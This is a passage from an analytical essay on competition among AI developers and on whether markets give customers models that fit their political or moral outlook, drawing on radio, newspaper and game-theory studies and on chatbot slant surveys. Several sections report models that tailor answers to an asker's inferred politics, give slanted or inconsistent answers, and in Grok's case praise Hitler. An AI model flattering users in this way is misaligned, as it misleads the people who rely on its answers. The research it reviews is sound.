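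The lead in quality also changes often. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Naam counts 14 changes in the year before his essay, including four in the four weeks from mid-November 2025. These counts depend on which benchmarks are used, and may include times when a company overtook its own model. More importantly, all the changes Naam counts were among four companies.

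A market is concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales, but those firms can still compete hard if each would quickly lose customers by raising its price or falling behind. Two firms with identical products can compete harder than ten whose customers find it difficult to switch.

Frontier developers seem to compete more on quality than on price. In 2024, observers thought that leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of answering queries. That is no longer true of Anthropic, which took in about $16 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent at most $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers. It had other serving costs too, but in the entry model with five equal firms, serving costs would total 80 percent of revenue. The chip shortage may explain much of the difference, since rivals had little spare capacity to serve any customers they won by cutting prices. Anthropic's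 strength in programming probably helped too.

High margins leave room for more developers than the square-root formula allows. If each frontier developer kept 70 percent of its revenue after paying to serve customers, it would need sales of about $37 billion a year to cover Anthropic's $26 billion. Five developers would together need $186 billion, instead of the $650 billion the formula requires. If chips became plentiful and prices fell, the market would have room for fewer developers.

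This is a problem for the critics' more optimistic predictions. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies that each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only about 1 percent after running costs. That would leave each with $100 billion, just twice what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. With such thin margins, costly frontier research could continue only if the market were enormous or money came from elsewhere.

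Korinek and Vipra left open whether costs or revenue would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute bill was running at about six times its total for 2025. Its revenue has therefore grown faster, but it may have taken some of that revenue from competitors. A forecaster would need the same comparison for the whole industry to conclude that the market can hold more developers.

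### A few base models and many adaptations

Counting only the firms that train frontier models leaves out most of the companies that sell AI. Vipra and Korinek describe a possible market in which one or a few developers train the leading models and many other firms adapt them for particular uses. These firms can fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of specialised examples) or connect it to their own data and software.

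Fine-tuning needs far less computation than pre-training, and the business customer often already has the right data, such as a hospital's treatment records. The lower cost of entry leaves room for more firms. Suppose customers spend $1 billion a year on AI for hospitals. By the entry formula, the market would hold about three suppliers if each had to train its own base model for $100 million, but 20 if each could adapt an existing model for $2.5 million.

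Adapters depend on the base model's developer for continued access, which the developer may have a reason to withdraw if it enters the same business. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would not compete with its customers, but such a promise is weak protection for a firm that can't easily switch developers. Developers can also favour some adapters over others. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, so they could build products before their competitors.

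Rising prices are another risk. In 2023, several developers offered free chatbots, and many businesses built products on cheap access to models. Vipra and Korinek warned that these businesses might struggle to switch suppliers if prices rose, because they had designed their products around one.

An error or bias in a base model can also appear in every product built on it, and an adapter may not notice until customers are using the product. Twenty adapters of equal size would have an HHI of only 500, but if half of them used one base model and half used another, the HHI for base models would be 5,000.

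Open-weight models remove some of this dependence. The original developer can't switch off a copy that an adapter already has, and the adapter can choose where to run it. The adapter still needs chips and has to follow the licence, which can be restrictive. Meta's licence for Llama excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users. The developer may also keep its next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark and Alibaba with Qwen4-Max. The adapter could keep using the old weights, but its product would gradually fall behind unless another developer published something better.

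## Working out when competition gives customers an AI that fits their outlook

A market with a few base models and many adaptations could offer customers a wide range of outlooks or hardly any. In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner studied why competing radio stations might all broadcast the same kind of programme while smaller audiences got nothing they liked. Wildman and Owen's *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry* explains his model, which works for AI with few changes.

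### Suppliers and versions

In this example, 60 of 100 customers want an AI with outlook A, 25 want B and 15 want C. Each will use only an AI with the outlook they want, and products with the same outlook share its customers equally. Every customer is worth the same to a supplier, as every listener is to a radio station funded by advertising. Rivals with one product each enter one at a time and pick the outlook that brings them the most customers. The table compares them with a monopolist that keeps adding products.

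| Product | Outlook a new rival picks | Customers it gets | Outlook the monopolist adds | Customers it gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | 60 | A | 60 |
| 2nd | A | 30 | B | 25 |
| 3rd | B | 25 | C | 15 |
| 4th | A | 20 | None | 0 |
| 5th | A or C | 15 | None | 0 |
| 6th | C or A, whichever the fifth left | 15 | None | 0 |

The second rival chooses half of A's customers over all of B's. The third would get only 20 customers from A, so it serves B. No one serves C's customers until the fifth or sixth rival enters. The monopolist gains nothing from a second A product, so it satisfies everyone with three products, one for each group. A forecaster therefore has to predict the number of suppliers and the number of versions separately.

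No supplier will serve C unless C's 15 customers cover the cost of a product, and for AI that cost depends on what the supplier has to build. If each of the 100 customers represents 10,000 people who pay $240 a year, C's customers bring in $36 million a year. That would easily pay for adapting an existing model at the $2.5 million assumed earlier for hospital AI, but it would cover only about twelve hours of Anthropic's research and training compute. A small group can therefore hope for an adapted model or a special setting, but not for its own frontier developer.

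Steiner's case for monopoly fails if all 100 customers would accept a bland product, D, rather than go without AI. The monopolist can then win everyone with D alone and has no reason to pay for anything else. With two rivals, one will offer A and take 60 customers, while the other offers D and keeps the remaining 40. Competition then gives A's customers what they want, and only B's and C's customers have to compromise. An assistant that avoids taking sides may be like D, since people who want one closer to their own views may still prefer it to none.

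Which groups firms serve also depends on how customers pay. Advertisers pay for the size of an audience, not for how much its members value the product. If customers pay directly, and C's would each pay $50 a month and everyone else $20, C would be worth $750 a month and half of A only $600, so the second rival would serve C. Wildman and Owen report that direct payment generally weakens firms' tendency to crowd into the largest group but doesn't eliminate it. A flat monthly fee captures only part of this advantage, because customers who value the product highly pay no more than those who barely value it.

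Direct payment also gives a monopolist a reason to offer too little variety. If customers who would prefer B already subscribe to the monopolist's A version for want of anything better, adding a B version would mostly take sales from its own product. A newcomer with a B version would gain all of those customers. But its entry could leave other people worse off, because the A version would lose revenue and the monopolist might spend less on it.

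Wildman and Owen also distinguish variety of content from variety of independent sources. One company with three versions can offer as much variety of content as three companies. But if it withdrew the version for outlook B, or changed what it counts as outlook B, B's customers would have no other company to turn to.

### What happened when radio stations merged

Economists later used American radio to test whether common ownership increases variety. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let one company own up to eight stations in the largest local markets, up from four. In *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, Berry and Waldfogel (2001) compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997. Average concentration, measured by the HHI, rose from 1,272 to 2,096, and the average number of owners per market fell from 18.6 to 14.9. Because the law allowed more consolidation in larger markets, Berry and Waldfogel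 could compare markets by how much consolidation was permitted, not just by where companies had chosen to merge.

Theory alone could not predict the result. In one example, listeners' tastes lie along a line from 0 to 1, and two rival stations both broadcast at the midpoint. If one owner buys both, it moves them to ¼ and ¾, which gives listeners more variety and raises profit per station by over 80 percent. In another example, listeners are less willing to accept a programme far from their taste, and three independent stations broadcast at ⅕, ½ and ⅘. A single owner closes the middle station and moves the other two towards the centre.

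In the actual markets, consolidation reduced the number of new stations but increased the number of formats, such as country or jazz, per station. In some versions of the analysis, the total number of formats also rose. Stations with the same owner were more likely than unrelated stations to broadcast similar formats. Berry and Waldfogel suspect that owners chose similar formats to leave no gap for a newcomer.

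A count of formats can overstate variety, since 14 of the top 30 songs on "rock" stations were also in the top 30 on "alternative" ones. Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, found that owners who bought competing music stations made them more different from each other but also more like other owners' stations, so overall variety did not increase. The two studies support Steiner's claim that a single owner avoids duplicating its own products, but not his hope that listeners end up with much more choice.

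An AI company can add a version more cheaply than a radio company can add a station, so a single owner is more likely to offer variety. It can also use these versions to fill gaps in the market that a newcomer might have entered.

### What newspapers can teach about slant

Newspapers are a closer comparison than music formats, because an outlook is a matter of belief rather than taste. In *The Market for News* (2005), the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assumed that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that papers can slant stories to please them. In their model, when readers share a belief, competition lowers the price of newspapers but doesn't remove the slant, because every paper wants the same readers. When readers disagree, rival papers appeal to readers with different beliefs and slant towards the extremes.

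Steiner's stations offer similar programs while these newspapers take different slants, mainly because the newspapers charge their readers. Two newspapers with the same slant would have to undercut each other, but two with opposite slants can each keep a higher price. A reader of both could still piece together a fairly balanced account. AI suppliers that charge for their products have the same incentive to differ if customers choose between them partly by outlook.

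Owners have beliefs too, and a customer might worry more about those. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared how much owners and readers influence a newspaper's slant. They searched the record of the 2005 Congress for phrases that one party used much more than the other, such as "death tax" among Republicans and "estate tax" among Democrats. They then counted these phrases in more than 400 American daily papers to place each paper on a scale between the parties. They used circulation figures and the politics of each area to estimate how strongly readers preferred a like-minded paper and which slant would have earned each paper the most. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less.

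This suggests that a supplier's wish for sales can outweigh its owner's opinions, which is encouraging for customers. Most American cities had only one daily paper, so papers' slant followed local readers even without a local rival. But a paper in a conservative town has mostly conservative readers, whereas a large AI developer sells across the whole country and abroad. If it offers everyone the same behaviour, a developer that follows its customers will follow their average outlook, or that of the businesses that pay most.

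Unlike a newspaper, which prints one edition for all its readers, an AI model can answer each person differently at little extra cost. This could help customers, because a single AI product could cover A, B and C, which no station or newspaper in these studies could do. But a slant may be harder to notice in an AI than on a front page, which everyone can read and argue about, because conversations with an AI are private.

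### When providers have aims of their own

In the models so far, suppliers want only customers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies suppliers that want to influence what a customer does. In its example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a drug company. Every sponsor wants patients to recover, other things being equal, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

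In the model, the customer must choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't fully know and the providers know more about. Each provider commits to a rule for conducting conversations, which in practice means releasing an AI model. The customer sees how the AI models behave, consults them and then acts. Her *utility* u(a, y) is how well action a serves her when the facts are y, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each provider i has its own utility Uᵢ(a, y).

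The central condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to the customer's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible state of the facts. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the largest error. No single provider has to share her aims. In the doctor's case a plain average works if every relevant drug company sponsors an AI, because each prescription that one company gains is one that the others lose.

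In an *equilibrium*, no provider could do better by changing its own model alone. The benchmark is what the customer would get from a single provider with exactly her aims. In one version of the game, she tries all the models and then uses only the best. In every equilibrium of that version, she gets at least the benchmark minus 2ε. If the benchmark is 0.9, she is guaranteed 0.8 when ε is 0.05 but only 0.3 when ε is 0.3.

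A case with two providers shows why this works. Let b measure how far the customer's actions advance some political cause. One provider wants u + 2b and the other wants u − b. With weights of one third and two thirds,

⅓(u + 2b) + ⅔(u − b) = u

so the condition holds exactly. Now suppose that the customer is using a poor model, and that the ideal one would raise u by 3 points. Either provider could win her by offering it. The first will refuse only if the ideal model lowers b by at least 1.5, and the second only if it raises b by at least 3. Both can't be true, so one of them gains by offering the ideal model, and the poor one can't last.

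Having ten providers doesn't help if they all want u + b, because any mix of their aims is still u + b. If the ideal model would raise u by 3 and lower b by 5, each provider would lose 2 by offering it, so all ten keep the biased model. Adding just one provider with the opposite bias could change that, whereas adding more with the same aims would not.

The paper also considers accidental biases, where every developer aims at u but misses in a random direction. These errors average out slowly as the number of providers grows. For a choice among ten actions in ten possible situations, the paper's formula gives 415 as the number of independent providers needed to be 95 percent sure that their unweighted average comes within 0.1 of u. A well-chosen weighted average may need far fewer. Even so, a market with about five frontier developers can't count on random errors to cancel.

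Collina and colleagues tested whether mixes of models come closer to a customer's aims than single models do. They had a language model judge 1,000 moral scenarios while following instructions to act as an ordinary person, and treated its answers as the customer's aims. They then created 100 slightly different judges by rewording those instructions. The best weighted mix had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single judge. When they used people's actual film ratings as the target, the reduction was 71 to 75 percent. A plain average of the judges did worse on films than the best single judge, so the weights matter.

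These figures show only that a good mix can exist. The customer never uses the mix. It is a step in the proof that some provider would gain by treating her well. Rewordings of one instruction are also much more alike than rival companies' interests are. In small simulated games with up to six providers, the customer always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second provider brought much of the benefit. But the simulated providers followed the theory's rules, so the games are weak evidence of how real companies behave.

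The model also leaves out revenue, the most ordinary reason to please a customer. Its providers care about what she does but earn nothing when she picks them. If each of the ten biased providers also valued her subscription at 3 points, a provider that won it by offering the ideal AI model would lose 2 points and gain 3. Competition for revenue can therefore help even when every provider has the same bias, as long as she can tell which AI model serves her better.

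### One model for everyone or one for each customer

A sequel by Collina, Goel and colleagues, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), examines whether competition can serve many customers with different aims at once. It compares personalised models, which can treat each customer differently, with anonymous ones, which follow the same rule for everybody.

For personalised models, the condition is that each provider's aims split into separate parts, each depending on one customer's actions, and that each customer's aims match a weighted mix of the providers' parts that concern her. A provider can then offer one customer her ideal model without changing anything for the others. The argument about the two providers therefore applies to each customer, so each does nearly as well as she would with a provider that shared her aims. If the providers' aims split only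 approximately, this guarantee is weaker for customers who matter little to the providers.

The same condition isn't enough when models are anonymous. The counterexample in the sequel is abstract, but a story about two investors can illustrate it. Each wants to know which one of ten shares will rise. An investor gets 1 for picking the right share, 0.2 for staying out of the market and nothing for a wrong pick. A blind guess earns 0.1 on average, so an uninformed investor stays out. Two AI providers know the answer. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if investor 1 picks correctly and 0.75 if investor 2 stays out. Provider 2 has the opposite preferences.

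| What the providers do | Investor 1 | Investor 2 | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reveal nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Provider 1 releases an anonymous model that reveals the answer | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Provider 1 tells only investor 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each provider tells its favoured investor | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With anonymous models, a provider that helps one investor also helps the other and loses by it, so both providers can keep revealing nothing. With personalised models, provider 1 gains by privately telling investor 1 the answer, and provider 2 then gains by telling investor 2. Both investors end up informed, and both providers end up worse off than when they revealed nothing. The example proves only that competition between anonymous models can get stuck with both providers silent. It doesn't have to, because if both were already revealing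 the answer, neither could restore the silence alone.

A new customer can also make an existing one worse off. In another of the paper's examples, a provider tells its only customer everything. Then a second customer arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed. With an anonymous model, the provider now does best by telling neither customer anything. The first customer would have kept her guarantee with personalised models.

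Anonymous models can serve everyone under the stronger condition that each provider's aims are a weighted mix of the customers' own. Such a provider never wants to withhold information from any customer, but it must also be able to tell customers everything it knows, or to ask who they are and answer accordingly. Asking adds one round of conversation, which matters little in a long exchange.

Tests of both conditions used American opinion surveys from 2017 and 2021, with demographic groups as the customers and language models as the providers. Mixes of several models matched each group better than the best single model did, though people who called themselves very conservative were consistently the hardest political group to match. Errors were 30 to 40 percent larger under the stronger condition. Its guarantee is also reduced by 2ε times a factor that depends on how much weight some provider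 gives the worst-served group. With one model, that factor was about 7 at best and over 10,000 at worst. Even at 7, an ε of 0.1 would lower the guarantee by 1.4 on a scale that ends at 1, so it would guarantee nothing. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced the factor.

Collina and colleagues treat open-weight models as anonymous, because everyone downloads the same weights. This is too pessimistic where other firms adapt those weights for particular groups, since each adaptation can behave differently. But somebody has to pay for the adaptation, so Steiner's question of whether 15 customers are enough applies here too.

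### Checking the assumptions against the AI market

Both papers assume that providers commit to how their models behave. This is reasonable for a model's weights, which are expensive to train and stay the same after release. It is less reasonable for a service whose hidden instructions the developer can change from one day to the next. A customer could choose an AI for its balanced answers and find a different balance a month later. Downloaded weights offer much firmer commitment because the developer can't change the customer's copy, but they make personal treatment harder than a closed service does. An open-weight model that a church or school adapts and runs for its own members could offer both commitment and personal treatment.

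Customers also have to compare models accurately, and Collina and colleagues admit that their ideal customer reasons better than real people can. Suppose one model favours its sponsor's position in 50 percent of its answers and another in 60 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a customer would have to grade nearly 400 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few people will do that, though a consumer group or a church could do it for many. Comparing models on contested questions is harder still, because customers disagree about which answers are biased. Some may reward an AI for agreeing with them. Competition will then produce agreeable models that may serve their users badly, much as it produced slanted newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory.

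The guarantees also fail if providers coordinate. In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its behavior alone, but several may gain by changing together. In the story of the two investors, each provider gets 0.75 if both stay silent and 0.25 if they compete, so they have a strong reason to agree to stay silent. A few firms that watch one another's products closely could reach this agreement without discussing it, which is easier for three firms than for ten.

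The hardest condition to meet may be that developers have different biases. Drug companies have opposite interests because a sale for one is a loss for another. Some interests of AI developers conflict in the same way, such as the wish to recommend their own products, but others are shared. If every developer wants people to rely on AI more than is good for them, no mix of their aims will cancel that out. Developers also train on similar text, and they may hire from the same places and fear the same bad publicity, which could give them a similar outlook. Followers that train on a leader's answers may copy its assumptions along with its skills.

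Finally, differences in ability can outweigh differences in outlook. Suppose B's customers would pay $10 a month extra for an AI that shares their views, but the best A product does their work so much better that it is worth $30 more to them. They will choose the A product, so a supplier of B will fail even though 25 people wanted what it sold. The sequel's guarantee has a similar limit, because its benchmark is an aligned provider with only the information that all the providers in the mix share. If the one provider with the opposite bias is a follower whose model has less information than the leaders' models, B's customers are guaranteed no more than an aligned follower could give them. In a compute-led world, ability would outweigh outlook more often for demanding work, but outlook would have a better chance of deciding the choice for letters and lesson plans.

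## Measuring how well the AI on offer fits customers' outlooks

To predict whether customers will find an AI that suits them, a forecaster has to ask people how they want an AI to answer contested questions, compare their answers with what the available models write, and work out how much of a model's ability they would give up for a better fit. The forecaster can't tell this from the number of suppliers.

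### From a survey to a measure of fit

Suppose the contested questions are about American politics. For each one, a customer chooses a point on a scale from −2 (only left-wing arguments) through 0 (both sides equally) to +2 (only right-wing arguments), and says how much the question matters to her. Her choice describes the answer she wants from an AI, which may differ from her own opinion. For example, someone who opposes the death penalty may still want to read the case for it.

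The forecaster then puts the same questions to each model many times, in the words people normally use, and independent raters place the answers on the same scale. The distance between customer i and model j is

d(i, j) = Σ w(i, q) × |x(i, q) − y(j, q)| / Σ w(i, q)

where x is the answer the customer wants to question q, y is the model's average answer, w is the weight she gives the question, and the sums run over all the questions. It is important to compare answers before averaging. A model that is far left on taxes and far right on abortion averages 0, but it would suit nobody who wants balance on both.

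Finally, the forecaster finds each customer's nearest model and records how many points that model scores below the best one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If two models are equally near, the customer takes the more capable one.

In this invented example, 1,000 people choose among five suppliers, and each person wants the same kind of answer to every question. A, B and C are the three largest suppliers.

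| Supplier | Position | Points behind the best model |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | −0.7 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| D | −1.4 | 8 |
| E | +1.2 | 16 |

The next table gives each group's nearest supplier, the distance to it and the points lost. In the last column, customers can use personal settings to move the three largest suppliers' models by up to 0.6 in either direction.

| Answer wanted | People | All five suppliers | Three largest only | Three largest with settings |
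|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 150 | D: 0.1 away, 8 points lost | B: 0.8 away, 2 lost | B: 0.2 away, 2 lost |
| −0.5 | 200 | A: 0 away, 0 lost | A: 0 away, 0 lost | A: 0 away, 0 lost |
| 0 | 350 | C: 0 away, 3 lost | C: 0 away, 3 lost | A: 0 away, 0 lost |
| +0.5 | 180 | C: 0.5 away, 3 lost | C: 0.5 away, 3 lost | C: 0 away, 3 lost |
| +1.5 | 120 | E: 0.3 away, 16 lost | C: 1.5 away, 3 lost | C: 0.9 away, 3 lost |
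| People within 0.3 | | 820 | 550 | 880 |
| Average points lost | | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

If a distance of 0.3 counts as a good fit, losing the two small suppliers leaves 270 more people without a good fit. Personal settings more than make up for the loss, and customers also get more capable models. But the 120 people furthest to the right are worse off than they were with supplier E.

The result depends on how close a fit the forecaster requires. If a distance of 0.5 is close enough, all 1,000 people have a good fit with five suppliers, compared with 880 with settings. Supplier E's customers also give up 16 points to get their fit, which is the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If they refuse to, only 700 people have a good fit with the five suppliers by the stricter standard.

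A random sample of 1,000 people gives percentages with a margin of error of about three points. Errors in the models' positions can be much larger, because those positions depend on how researchers ask the questions.

### How users and reporters judge the models

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of AI models' answers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed people the answers without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

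In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round from the late summer of 2025. Respondents judged xAI's Grok the most left-wing, although its owner, Elon Musk, often attacks "woke" AI. Gemini was the only major model they didn't see as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than others did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models. Individual answers varied more than these averages suggest. On the death penalty, respondents placed Alibaba's Qwen well to the left, Gemini in the middle and Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right.

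Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. If people want the same from an assistant they use every day, many customers are close to 0 on the scale and a single neutral model could suit them. But rating answers in a survey is different from choosing an adviser. American party politics is also only part of an outlook, and a devout customer may not want balance on questions of faith.

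In June 2026, the Washington Post put the same team's questions to six newer models, and a reporter checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments as 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Gab's Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

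The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* repeated the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions step by step. The last step also dropped "fringe" questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, leaving those on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

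| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 may still be slanted, because an answer can mention both sides and favour one. Under stricter scoring, 72.6 percent of its answers in the last row showed some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. AI models did most of this scoring, although the author checked samples by hand. The size of the slant varied greatly between tests, but Claude was more balanced than GPT-5.5 in all of them.

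Even the ranking can change in a longer conversation. The company Vetto tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with one AI model playing the user and four others as judges. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 30 percent. A company's own benchmark with AI judges is weak evidence. But customers have long conversations, and a model that gives a balanced first answer may not stay balanced when a user keeps challenging it.

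### Why questionnaires can mislead

Many researchers test models with questionnaires written for people, such as the Political Compass Test, a list of statements to agree or disagree with. A model's answers may depend on who it appears to be talking to. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six models. They kept the questions the same and changed only a sentence in which the asker introduced themselves.

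One study compared each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans on 500 questions that sharply divide the two American parties. When askers didn't introduce themselves, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

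Törnberg and Schimmel think the models treat an unidentified asker as someone who expects left-leaning answers. When they asked the models to describe this person, 94 percent of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most divisive questions, the models predicted 75 percent of the time that the asker wanted the answer Democrats prefer. Models that began further left also moved further right when the asker was a Republican. This fits their explanation, but they tested only six models, and those that began further left had more room to move right.

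A conservative who mentions her politics may therefore get a much better fit than a standard test predicts. But the AI may be guessing her views from her party. If a Catholic opposes both abortion and the death penalty, she agrees with each party on only one of the two issues, so a model that is told only how she votes will get one of her views wrong.

Models also tend to agree with statements they are given. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier research showing this tendency and how it can skew agree-or-disagree tests. Suppose left-wing people would agree with 30 of a test's 50 statements and right-wing people with the other 20. A model that agreed with everything would seem to lean left, even if it had no consistent position. Researchers can detect this by including the reverse of each statement.

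A more realistic method is to give models the kind of work customers give them. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 ways of asking for writing help, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with 212 political issues. They tested eight models from late 2024 and used one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, to classify the texts as for, against or neutral. On more than 70 percent of the issues, each model took one stance in at least half its texts, although the requests were neutral. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 issues, and on 111 of those its usual stance was for or against, not neutral. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but most of the issues are disputed.

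### How much rival models resemble one another

In *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues tested eight models from four families and found their stances strikingly similar on the vast majority of issues. They compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, and all eight were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. In terms of the example above, several suppliers stood at almost the same point on the scale.

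*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the similarity extends far beyond politics. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with unrelated answers near 0 and identical ones at 1. Answers from different models to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases.

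These scores are high partly because two answers to the same request will be fairly similar whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang's team treated as strong repetition. Jiang's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so answering the same request doesn't explain all of their similarity. Nobody has yet collected human answers to the same requests to see whether they are much more varied.

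Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang's team had described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, and the rest used many different images. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, so the models can already give unusual answers, and customers can get more of them by asking.

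Variety in metaphors is a poor measure of variety in outlook, because two essays can defend opposite policies in the same style. *IssueBench* gives more direct evidence of similar outlooks, though the models it tested are now old. In the Post's test, newer models differ considerably in balance, with Gemini at one end and GPT-5.5 at the other, but none of the six leans right overall.

### How far customers can move a model

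Personal settings accounted for much of the fit in the invented survey, so it matters whether real models respond to them. Röttger and colleagues found that, in writing tasks, users could get any stance on most issues by asking for it, but a model's stronger tendencies were harder to overcome. Westwood's team found that a simple request for neutrality made answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans.

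Models adopt some political outlooks more readily than others. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), every model moved in the intended direction on the Political Compass Test when told to be "right-authoritarian". Instructions to be "left-libertarian" had mixed results, and one small Qwen model moved the opposite way on economic questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that larger models move further toward the political roles they are given, most clearly in Google's Gemma family. Only sufficiently large models benefited from detailed descriptions of a role. When told to be both left-wing and authoritarian, models followed the left-wing part much more reliably than the authoritarian part.

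A customer with an unusual combination of views may therefore need a large model as well as a careful description. These two studies used questionnaires, so their results may not apply to ordinary writing. A forecaster can check this by applying the settings and then repeating the realistic tasks.

People who have a model's weights can change it more deeply. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages and shifted their political answers by adjusting some of their attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. This doesn't require full fine-tuning, so a church or a political party could afford it. The models gave their most left-libertarian answers in English, so how well a model fits customers may depend on the language they use.

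### Suppliers that promised a different outlook

Grok is the most prominent attempt to sell an AI with a different outlook. Musk has promoted it as "truth-seeking" and anti-"woke". In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. On transgender rights, it gave only a right-wing position. The Decoder notes that Musk holds the same view and reads Grok's answer as a sign of deliberate intervention. The Decoder suggests that Grok otherwise resembles its rivals because xAI trained it on the same data, or even on their outputs.

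Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. An owner can evidently change a model's outlook, but customers can't be sure how it will change next. In 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler, views that very few conservatives share. xAI said in January 2026 that X and Grok together reached about 600 million people a month, but this includes people who use X without using Grok.

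Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its Arya model "with Christian values and conservative principles". In the Post's test, Arya made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. A customer who chose Arya for its description would have been badly misled, at least on the test's questions. Brookings also found that chatbots from conservative social media sites performed unevenly.

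Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a public model, in September 2025. They promised openness rather than a political side, and published the model's training data and methods. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 percent of the text was not in English. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, so by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. The telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus to businesses, and anyone can download it.

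A customer who distrusts hidden instructions may value that openness even if Apertus's answers resemble those of other models. The number of languages a model supports doesn't measure fit, because a model can produce text in Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages, and still reflect Californian assumptions. Other public projects adapt existing models instead of training their own. AI Singapore, for example, has built its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages partly on open weights from Google and Alibaba.

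The American company Perplexity used the same approach to change how a model handles political topics. In February 2025, it published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. In Perplexity's own tests, the new version reasoned about as well as the original. For customers, this is the most encouraging of these cases, because Perplexity changed a specific behaviour without a frontier training budget and apparently without much loss of ability. The adapted model still starts behind the leaders, since open-weight models trail them by several months.

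### How governments change the range

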